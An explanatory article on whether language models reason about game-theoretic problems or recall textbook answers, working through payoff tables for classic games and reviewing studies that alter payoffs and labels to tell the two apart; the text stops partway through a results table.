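# Do language models reason about games or recite textbook answers?

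## What is the question, and what game theory does it require?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Game theorists call any such situation a game, including chess, price wars and police interrogations. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. People use these models to answer questions, write code or act for them. Researchers describe a game to a model, ask for a move, and compare the move with what game theory recommends.

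The comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher describes the Prisoner's Dilemma, probably the best-known game in the field, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The model defects and correctly explains that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. It may have worked this out from the payoffs, but almost the same explanation appears in thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and web pages. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, and scholars have written about it ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in October 2025, reports 62,000 Google Scholar results for the game's name. A model that had only stored the standard answer, and attached it to anything that looked like a Prisoner's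 Dilemma, would produce the same move and explanation.

Recall here means giving an answer stored from training text because the game looks familiar, without using the payoffs given. Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out, from the payoffs and rules given, what each action leads to in view of what others are likely to do. Researchers disagree about which of these models are doing. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspect that models may rely on "memorized strategies from pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason, partly because those in its tournaments met situations that no earlier tournament can have contained, and partly because models from different developers played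 in recognizably different styles. The difference in style is weak evidence, since models that learned from different text could have stored different habits. The new situations are stronger evidence, though a model can still apply an old rule of thumb to a new sequence of moves.

Recall is harmless to someone who relies on a model if the situation matches the textbook game, but it can cause harm when the situation only resembles that game and the difference changes the best move. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes AI agents (models that take actions on someone's behalf) that already negotiate terms with suppliers. An agent that followed the textbook advice to defect could push for harsh terms with a supplier the company will depend on for years, even though a long relationship is a different game with different good moves.

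Users also can't count on noticing when a model plays badly. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell goods for 69 of its employees, a trial it describes in *Project Deal*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals. The trial did not compare reasoning with recall, so it bears only on whether users notice poor play.

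### The Prisoner's Dilemma: best responses and dominant actions

A payoff table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. Here is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from Georgousis and colleagues. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's. The players choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
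|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. We find Player 1's best responses one column at a time. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 4 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, so defecting is the best response. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so defecting is again the best response.

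An action is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternatives whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant here, so Player 1 doesn't need to predict what Player 2 will do. If Player 2 cooperates with probability *q*, Player 1's average payoff is 1 + 3*q* from cooperating and 2 + 4*q* from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + *q* for every possible *q*. The payoffs are symmetric, so defection is dominant for Player 2 as well.

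A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The equilibrium is pure if each player simply plays one action. One can find the pure equilibria of a small table by testing every cell:

- Both cooperate (4, 4): either player could switch to defection and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium.
- One cooperates and the other defects (1, 6 or 6, 1): the cooperator could switch and get 2 instead of 1, so neither of these cells is an equilibrium.
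- Both defect (2, 2): a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1. Nobody gains by moving, so this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The dilemma is that when both players choose their dominant action, each gets 2, although each could have had 4. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action, but the outcome need not be good for anyone.

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs: the temptation to defect on a cooperator (6 here) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (4), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (2), which exceeds the payoff of a lone cooperator (1), traditionally called the "sucker". The literature writes this as T > R > P > S, and any numbers in that order will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure but no prisoners, in which two people each own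 a cap and would prefer the other's. Both do better by swapping caps than by keeping their own, but each does better still by keeping one cap and receiving the other. A player who reasons identifies the game by the order of its payoffs, while one who recalls a textbook answer may look for the prisoners.

Payoffs in game theory stand for everything a player cares about, which need not be the player's own money or points. Nachbar (2023) points out in *Game Theory Basics I* that altruistic players do not violate the theory, since their concern for others belongs in the payoffs. For a player who cares only about the two players' total, the four cells of the table are worth 8, 7, 7 and 4. Cooperation is then the dominant action, because it yields 8 rather than 7 if the other player cooperates, and 7 rather than 4 if the other defects. So cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a mistake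 only for a player whose goal is its own score, and a researcher who wants to count it as an error has to tell the model that this is the goal.

### Stag Hunt: two equilibria

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a typical version:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
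| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant, because the best response to stag is stag (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and the best response to hare is hare (3 rather than 0). The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

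A player's best choice depends on how likely the other is to cooperate. If Player 2 hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag gives Player 1 an average payoff of 4*q*, while hunting hare gives 3 for certain. Stag is the better choice only when *q* is above three quarters. A player who has no idea what the other will do and assumes even odds would expect 2 from hunting stag, and so should hunt hare.

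Stag Hunt is a useful comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma because the two payoff tables are so alike. They differ in whether the payoff from mutual cooperation is higher than the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Changing the 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma table to 3 turns it into a Stag Hunt, where "always defect" is no longer sound advice. Stag Hunt is also harder to grade, because whether stag or hare is the right choice depends on what the player had reason to expect the other player to do.

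### Matching pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors: why players randomize

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match and Player 2 wins if they differ:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In every cell the loser would rather have chosen the other side of the coin, so no cell is an equilibrium. The solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one player randomizes. Here both players choose heads half the time.

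To see why, suppose Player 2 plays heads with probability *q*. Player 1 then earns 2*q* − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. At *q* = 1/2, both averages are zero. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) explains that Player 1 then has no incentive to depart from an even split. At any other value, Player 1 can profit. If Player 2 plays heads 60% of the time, for example, Player 1 wins an average of 0.2 per round by always playing heads. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so only an even split by both players leaves neither anything to exploit.

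In a mixed equilibrium like this one, a player's probabilities must leave the *other* player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs, which surprises many people. Nachbar warns that people often calculate the probabilities correctly and then assign them to the wrong player. This error doesn't change the answer in standard matching pennies, because both players mix evenly, but it gives a wrong answer when the payoffs are lopsided.

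Rock-Paper-Scissors works the same way with three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Any fixed choice loses to a player who predicts it. Nachbar's example is Bart Simpson, who plays rock every time against his sister Lisa and loses to paper.

The case for playing each action one third of the time takes only a few lines. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The opponent's average payoff is then:

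- *s* − *p* from playing rock,
- *r* − *s* from playing paper,
- *p* − *r* from playing scissors.

These three numbers always add up to zero. They are all zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal. Otherwise, at least one is positive, and the opponent can gain on average by choosing the corresponding action. Nachbar gives the example of a mixture of one sixth rock, one third paper and one half scissors, against which an opponent can earn an average of one sixth per round by playing rock.

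Randomizing equally guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, but it also gains nothing on average against one as predictable as Bart, even though always playing paper would beat him. The probabilities are equal only because every win is worth the same amount. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed, but a mixed equilibrium need not use equal probabilities.

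### One-shot and repeated play

The game so far is one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. If they play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and both know which round is the last, they should still defect in every round, according to the standard argument. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. If the game has no known last round, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, threatening to defect forever after any defection is enough if the chance of another round is at least one half. A researcher who asks for a move in a repeated game therefore also has to state what the players know about its length.

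### Three terms for language models

Contamination is the presence of a test item, or its answer, in a model's training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders usually cannot check for a particular item, but the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is almost certainly in it. Contamination is sometimes deliberate. *GIFT* (2026) trained models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and other classic games to move them toward equilibrium play. A good score on those games afterwards would be weak evidence of how such a model handles an unfamiliar one.

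A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It might go through the payoff table column by column, as above. A reasoning-trained model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts), to work through problems at length before answering. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to calculate from the payoffs it has been given. But when a game uses a textbook's numbers, the model may be recalling the derivation as well as the answer, because the textbook prints both.

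## What could a model remember about a game, and which changes would expose it?

The simplest thing a model could remember about a game is the answer that goes with its name. In training text, "Prisoner's Dilemma" often appears near "defect" and "Rock-Paper-Scissors" near "one third each", so a model can produce the answer from the name alone. Silva asked Mistral v0.3, a small open model, for the equilibrium of matching pennies by name, and it correctly answered that each player should choose heads half the time. But when Silva asked it to play the game 1,000 times, it chose heads 77.9% of the time.

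A model may also have stored a template, a pattern it recognizes without the game's name, and the answer that usually goes with it. The pattern could be a story about two prisoners in separate cells, the words "cooperate" and "defect", or four payoffs in the order T > R > P > S. Templates cover more games than names do, but they can also mislead the model, for example when someone keeps the prisoners in the story but changes the payoffs.

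Finally, a model may have learned a general method, such as searching a payoff table for best responses one column at a time. A model that applies the method correctly works out its answer from the payoffs it is given, even though it learned the method from text, as students do. If it were repeating a stored answer instead, it would give the same answer after the payoffs changed.

Templates and methods are not sharply distinct. A model that checks the order of four payoffs and then looks up the matching game has partly used the payoffs. If it had a template for every possible order, it would find the best responses in every two-by-two game. It would still fail when the answer depends on the exact payoffs, as in most mixed equilibria, or when a game has more actions than its templates cover.

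### Are famous games contaminated at all?

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested models on four classic games and eleven randomly generated ones. They argue that the classic games pose no data leakage problem, because each is "a class of games rather than a specific instance". Infinitely many payoff tables are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so no training set contains them all. The researchers add that behavior can vary a lot between games of the same type.

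The argument has some force when the answer depends on the payoffs. One of the four games is Hawk-Dove, in which each player wants to stand firm only if the other gives way. Its mixed equilibrium changes with the payoffs, so an answer memorized from one instance may be wrong for another. But defection is dominant in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that recognizes the game can answer correctly even if it has never seen those payoffs.

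The payoffs are also well known. The Prisoner's Dilemma in *CHBench* gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) calls this "the standard payoff matrix from experimental economics", and *GIFT* trained models on a dilemma with the same payoffs.

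Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a leak. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines "contamination" as the presence of the benchmark itself in the training data, and treats it as one form of the wider problem of leakage. By that definition, a new payoff table can be uncontaminated even though its answer is on thousands of web pages. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased and translated test items in the training data also raise scores, and that standard filters can miss them.

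Other researchers remove the game's name because a model could use it to recall the textbook answer. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) leaves game names out of its prompts so that models have to reason from the payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also drops the prison story and has models answer "blue" or "yellow". These precautions are sensible, but a model may still recognize the game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of risky scenarios built on classic games, reports that leading models classify the type of game very accurately, and that models better at this were also better at finding equilibria. This could be because models recognize a game and recall its answer, or because more capable models are better at both tasks.

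*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) provides more direct evidence by removing the cues step by step. Two copies of the same model played 50 rounds of the standard dilemma, answering without written reasoning. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first copy cooperated, averaged over several runs.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
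|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named "Prisoner's Dilemma" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, every payoff doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Cooperate" and "Defect" replaced by "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The best responses are the same in all four versions, so a player who used only the payoffs would behave the same way in each. Llama-3-8B almost always defected when the game's name was included, and defected much less often when it was removed. Removing the name made no difference to the three larger models. Their choices depended instead on the words used for the actions, which a researcher who removed only the name would have missed.

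The larger models' stored response also differed from the textbook one, since they cooperated in a game whose famous answer is to defect. Cooperation can be defensible over 50 rounds, but renaming the actions doesn't change which policy is right. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the results show that such cues can drive an answer, but not that they still do in newer models. That is enough to reject the general claim that classic games can't leak. The eleven random games in *CHBench* are much less likely to have this problem.

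### Changes that keep the right answer

A solution-preserving change alters a game's wording, labels or numbers but not the right answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, defecting beats cooperating by 2 points if the other player cooperates (6 against 4) and by 1 if the other defects (2 against 1). Defection stays dominant under any change to the payoffs that keeps both margins positive.

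**Renaming or reordering actions.** Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal definition. A new description is equivalent to the old game if every old action has exactly one new name and every combination of actions pays what it did before. If *u* is a player's payoff in the old game, *u′* its payoff in the new one, and *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ translate the two players' actions, then

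*u′*(*ℓ*₁(*a*₁), *ℓ*₂(*a*₂)) = *u*(*a*₁, *a*₂)

for every pair of actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. If "defect" becomes "square", the right answer is now "square".

New names can also mislead a model. Georgousis and colleagues kept the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but called the actions "stag" and "hare". Hare is dominant in this game, whereas a real Stag Hunt has no dominant action. They also reversed the names in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. The equilibrium is still to play each action one third of the time, so a model that recites it passes. The reversal matters against an opponent with a habit, because the way to beat someone who always plays rock is now to play scissors.

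Swapping the players changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both face the same choice. In an asymmetric game, the two roles can have different answers, so a model moved to the other role should give that role's answer.

**Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number** doesn't change their best responses. If we multiply everything by 10, Player 1 compares 60 with 40 and 20 with 10. The margins grow from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, but defecting still gives the higher payoff in both comparisons. Each player can have a different multiplier, because players find their best responses by comparing only their own payoffs.

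The multiplier has to be positive. *GIFT* multiplied some of its training tables by −1 and states that this preserves their equilibria, but it doesn't. The dilemma's payoffs become −4, −1, −6 and −2. Cooperating now gives −4 rather than −6 if the other player cooperates, and −1 rather than −2 if the other defects, so cooperation is dominant. Training a model on this table with the old answer key would reward the wrong action. Flipping the sign is harmless only if players now try to minimize their payoffs.

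In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use a dilemma of that kind, with penalties to minimize. They multiplied the penalties by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Theory predicts that this has no effect, which makes it an unusually clean test, but the five commercial models they tested changed their play. The prediction assumes that a player cares only about the stated penalties and isn't swayed by how the numbers look. Han and colleagues note that people don't always meet that standard either. So failing this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is reciting textbook answers.

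**Adding a constant wherever the opponent takes a given action.** Suppose each player gets 10 extra points whenever the *other* player defects:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 11, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 11 | 12, 12 |

If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets the bonus whether or not Player 1 defects, so the bonus can't affect Player 1's choice. Defecting still earns Player 1 more than cooperating, by 2 or by 1 depending on Player 2's move. But the dilemma is gone, because mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players. The payoffs no longer follow the order T > R > P > S, so a model that relied on that template would not recognize the game, while one that compared payoffs would defect as before.

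This holds only for players who want to maximize their own score. A player who cares about the two players' combined score should switch from cooperating to defecting.

The bonus also has to depend on the opponent's action. If Player 1 instead got 3 extra points whenever Player 1 *itself* cooperated, cooperating would become dominant, because it would earn more than defecting whether the opponent cooperated (7 points versus 6) or defected (4 versus 2).

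One change is to add a **dominated action**. For example, Player 1 could have a third action, "stall", that always pays it 0. Both existing actions always pay more, so Player 1 should never stall, and the equilibrium is still mutual defection.

Such an addition can make the game harder, though. Suppose that when Player 1 stalls, Player 2 gets 5 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Defection is then no longer dominant for Player 2, who first has to work out that Player 1 won't stall. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses such additions to turn small payoff tables into much larger ones with the same equilibrium.

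Positive multipliers and constants tied to the opponents' actions, alone or combined, preserve the equilibria of every game. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proved that no other change that replaces each payoff by a function of itself does this. Other changes may still preserve the equilibria of a particular game. For example, squaring the payoffs of our Prisoner's Dilemma gives 16, 1, 36 and 4, and defection is still dominant. But squaring the payoffs of the Stag Hunt from the previous section gives 16, 0, 9 and 9, which lowers the chance of cooperation needed to make hunting stag worthwhile from three quarters to nine sixteenths. So a researcher who alters payoffs in some other way has to solve the new game.

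Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of chess, describes it, the method compares a program's answers to related inputs and doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. For example, the evaluation of a chess position should stay the same when the position is rotated. This is useful in a game that is hard to grade, like Stag Hunt. We may not know whether a model should hunt stag, but its choice shouldn't change when the actions are renamed "circle" and "square".

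A model can be consistent by ignoring the game, so consistency alone doesn't show that it is reasoning. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues illustrate this with published results for older models, using choice rates they read off the original charts. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and a model gets 1 if it chooses each action as often when the game is described as a business meeting as when the same game is described as a conversation between friends. On a cautious version of the score, GPT-3.5 got 0.97 and GPT-4 got 0.65.

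In the business version, GPT-3.5 cooperated 9% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and only 19% in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is dominant. GPT-4 went from 0% to 100%, as the payoffs require. GPT-4 scored low on consistency because the friendly story raised its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0% to 99%. GPT-3.5 was more consistent, but it hardly responded to the payoffs. To detect this, a researcher needs to test games with different right answers.

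### From Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt

A test can change a game's payoffs without changing its solution. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* lists dilemmas with temptation payoffs of 4, 5, 6 and 7. If each game is played only once, a model that always recites "defect" is right in all of them.

In our dilemma, let the temptation payoff be *T* and let Player 2 cooperate with probability *q*. Player 1 then gets an average of 1 + 3*q* from cooperating and 2 + (*T* − 2)*q* from defecting. For *T* = 6, defecting is always better. If we lower *T* to 3, the table becomes:

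| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting now gives 2 + *q*, so cooperating is better when 1 + 3*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* > ½. This is a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect.

Defection stops being dominant when the temptation *T* falls below 4, the reward for mutual cooperation. Lowering *T* from 6 to 5 therefore leaves defection dominant, but lowering it from 4.1 to 3.9 does not. Comparing the two edits is useful because only the smaller one should matter.

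Georgousis and colleagues made a similar change by swapping the 4 and the 6, so that mutual cooperation yields 6 and defecting against a cooperator yields 4. The table still has the same four numbers, and they kept the words "cooperate" and "defect". They argue that a model that keeps defecting relies too much on the familiar template.

That suspicion is reasonable, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to defect should defect too. With these payoffs, defecting is the better choice if the other player's chance of cooperating is below one third. At even odds, a player would expect 3.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so a model that keeps defecting is either fairly pessimistic about its opponent or reciting.

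A researcher can remove the ambiguity by telling the model how the other player behaves. If the other player cooperates 80% of the time, then in the game with *T* = 3, cooperating gives an average of 3.4 and defecting gives 2.8, so the one right answer is to cooperate, which is the opposite of the textbook answer.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal wins

Suppose that paper beats rock by *a* points, scissors beats paper by *b* and rock beats scissors by *c*, with the loser losing the same amount. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, our average payoffs are:

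- *cs* − *ap* from rock,
- *ar* − *bs* from paper,
- *bp* − *cr* from scissors.

In equilibrium, each player must use all three actions. If the opponent never played rock, for instance, we could play scissors without risk of losing, and the opponent would then want to play rock. A player who uses all three actions must be indifferent between them, so their average payoffs are equal. These payoffs must also be zero, because the game is zero-sum and treats both players alike.

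Setting the first average to zero gives *cs* = *ap*, so *s* and *p* are in the proportion *a* to *c*. Setting the second to zero gives *ar* = *bs*, so *r* and *s* are in the proportion *b* to *a*. Together,

*r* : *p* : *s* = *b* : *c* : *a*.

The third average is then also zero. Each action's probability is proportional to the stake in the contest between the other two.

In the standard game *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, so players choose each move one third of the time. If paper beats rock by 3 and the other wins are still worth 1, the proportions are 1 : 1 : 3, so players choose rock one fifth of the time, paper one fifth and scissors three fifths. In Silva's version, paper beats rock by 2, and the same formula gives one quarter for rock, one quarter for paper and one half for scissors, which matches the equilibrium he reports.

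This result is easy to get wrong because paper becomes less common in equilibrium even though it can now win 3 points. If people played a lot of paper, scissors would beat them, and rock is risky because it can lose 3. Georgousis and colleagues, who used these payoffs, write that all three probabilities differ, although rock and paper are both one fifth. They also treat a shift toward the higher-reward actions as a sign of real adaptation, but a player who just noticed the biggest number could also shift toward paper.

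A very good player could also choose paper. Against an opponent who still plays the textbook mix of one third each, paper earns an average of two thirds of a point per round, more than any other action. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can find the equilibrium should ask for it directly or tell the model how the opponent plays.

### Matching pennies with a bigger prize

In Silva's version of matching pennies, Player 1 gets 7 instead of 1 when both players choose heads. Player 2 still loses 1, so the game is no longer zero-sum:

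| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 7, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let Player 2 choose heads with probability *q*. Player 1 gets an average of 7*q* − (1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. These are equal when 10*q* = 2, so Player 2 chooses heads one fifth of the time.

If Player 1 chooses heads with probability *p*, Player 2 gets 1 − 2*p* from heads and 2*p* − 1 from tails. Player 2's payoffs haven't changed, so *p* is still one half.

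So the player with the bigger prize keeps mixing evenly, while the opponent, whose payoffs haven't changed, has to mix differently. This follows from the rule in the previous section that each player's mix must leave the *other* player indifferent.

The game can therefore expose recitation only if the model plays as Player 2, because "half and half" is the right answer for Player 1. Silva gave the model Player 2's role, and it wrote code for an even coin toss, which would have been correct only for Player 1.

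### What a reciter, a guesser and a reasoner would do

A reciter gives the stored answer whenever a name, word, story or payoff pattern looks familiar. A guesser picks each action with equal probability. A reasoner uses the payoffs to maximize its own score, and plays the equilibrium unless it has information about how the other player behaves. A researcher has to ask many times to tell them apart, because a guesser also defects half the time.

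In the standard versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors and matching pennies, all three types of player behave identically. In the altered versions, the reciter and the guesser still do, because the reciter's stored answer is to choose at random with equal chances, as the guesser does. The Stag Hunt change makes all three behave differently, provided that the player knows how likely the other is to cooperate.

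The table leaves out some shortcuts. A player that always goes for its own biggest payoff would defect in the original dilemma, defect in the rescaled one and cooperate in the Stag Hunt, just as a reasoner would. But in the altered Rock-Paper-Scissors, it would always play paper and lose to scissors. A good set of tests therefore includes both games with a single best action and games that call for an uneven mix of actions.

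| Change | Reciter | Guesser | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, name removed or actions renamed | Defects if something still looks familiar; otherwise unpredictable | Defects half the time | Defects, under whatever name |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs multiplied by 10 | Defects if the game still looks familiar | Defects half the time | Defects |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 10 points added whenever the other player defects | Defects if it goes by the name or words; may not recognize the payoffs | Defects half the time | Defects |
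| Prisoner's Dilemma, dominated third action added | Defects if the game still looks familiar | Chooses the useless action a third of the time | Defects and never uses the new action |
| Temptation lowered from 6 to 3, other player cooperates 80% of the time | Defects | Defects half the time | Cooperates |
| Paper beats rock by 3 instead of 1 | One third each | One third each | Rock 1/5, paper 1/5, scissors 3/5 |
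| Matching pennies with a prize of 7, playing as Player 1 | Heads half the time | Heads half the time | Heads half the time |
| Same game after swapping seats, playing as Player 2 | Heads half the time | Heads half the time | Heads one fifth of the time |

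## What do models do when the payoffs of a famous game are changed?

Silva tried this in 2024 with two small open models but reported results for only one, Mistral v0.3. The model could state the equilibrium of matching pennies, but it chose heads 77.9% of the time. Telling it to play the equilibrium made its play slightly worse, raising heads to 81.6%. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it chose rock 51.6% of the time, scissors 48.4% and never paper, so an opponent who always played rock could not have lost a round.

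Silva then asked the model to make its choice by writing Python code. For the standard games, its code chose each action with equal probability, which is correct. For the altered games, it wrote nearly the same code, which was wrong. In his altered Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose scissors half the time, the code still chose each move a third of the time. It also reported a win or loss of 1 dollar after every round that wasn't a tie, even though paper beating rock was now worth 2.

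That looks like recall, but it is weak evidence about language models in general. Both models are very small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Silva prints a single code sample for each game, and in his prompts for the altered games he asked the model to choose a move but did not mention an equilibrium.

### Stating an equilibrium and playing it

If a model plays a lopsided share of heads, it may have failed to work out that it should randomize. It may also have worked this out but randomized badly, because language models are poor at producing random choices.

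Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated choosing to randomize from being able to do so by supplying the randomness. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players pick a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster horse wins a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each move, a program suggested one of the model's remaining horses at random, so the model could randomize by accepting the suggestion.

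The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly did not follow the suggestions, even when the prompt included the hint that random choice was the equilibrium. With that hint, the three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) tended to follow the suggestions when they played each other. Against the weaker models they chose their own horses, which makes sense because a predictable opponent can be beaten. Without the hint, o4-mini at one point proposed random choice as the equilibrium, but in later rounds it raised the possibility of a more complicated best strategy.

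Yang's measure only detects whether a model follows the suggestions, so a model that randomized in its own way would appear not to randomize. Still, the results suggest that some models can play a mixed equilibrium once they know it and have a source of randomness. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can *find* an equilibrium should therefore ask for the probabilities as well as moves. From Silva's 77.9%, we can tell that Mistral v0.3 didn't randomize evenly, but not whether it had worked out the 50% or remembered it.

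### A larger test

Georgousis and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, for a total of eight configurations.

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 16 rounds and Rock-Paper-Scissors for 24. Each game came in four versions: standard, with new payoffs, with new labels, and with both. The new payoffs turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt and made paper's win over rock worth 3 points. The new labels were "stag" and "hare" for the Prisoner's Dilemma actions, and in Rock-Paper-Scissors they reversed which move beats which.

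Each model played against copies of itself and against four scripted opponents:

- one that plays the equilibrium of a single round,
- one that repeats a fixed cycle of moves,
- one that responds to the model's most frequent move,
- one that responds to the model's latest move.

The researchers also varied the prompt. They asked the model to give a move straight away, to think step by step, or to consider several perspectives. In some runs they used voting, which meant sampling several answers and playing the most common one. They ran each pairing five times, or twice with voting. They told the models to maximize their points and showed them the earlier rounds, but the published prompts don't include the total number of rounds.

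Georgousis and colleagues conclude that new labels mainly hurt the weaker models, especially Mistral Large. They found new payoffs more revealing, because many models kept playing the three moves about equally often in Rock-Paper-Scissors and some remained too cautious in the Stag Hunt. The scores for every pairing, listed in their appendix, support a different reading.

One of their measures can't separate recall from reasoning. They count a model as understanding its opponent from the first round after which it scores at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects never scores less than the other player in that round. A model that recited "defect" every round, ignoring the payoffs and its opponent's moves, would therefore get a perfect score for understanding every opponent from round one.

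### The Prisoner's Dilemma with Stag Hunt payoffs

Some captions in the appendix appear to be mixed up. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, two copies of a model can't both average more than 4 points per round, or 64 over 16 rounds. Yet in the table captioned as the label-only version, many pairs get 96 points each, which is 6 per round and possible only with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The table captioned as changing both labels and payoffs has a ceiling of 64, so it must be the label-only game. The other two versions both use Stag Hunt payoffs, and one of them also uses the new labels, but the scores don't show which table is which.

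The table below uses this corrected reading. It gives the share of rounds in which each model cooperated with copies of itself in games without voting, averaged over the nine pairings of the three prompts. The figures are approximate because the appendix rounds each share to the nearest 10%.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Same payoffs, "stag" and "hare" | Stag Hunt payoffs, one version | Stag Hunt payoffs, other version |
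|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 100% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral Large | 86% | 57% | 93% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 18% | 64% | 44% |
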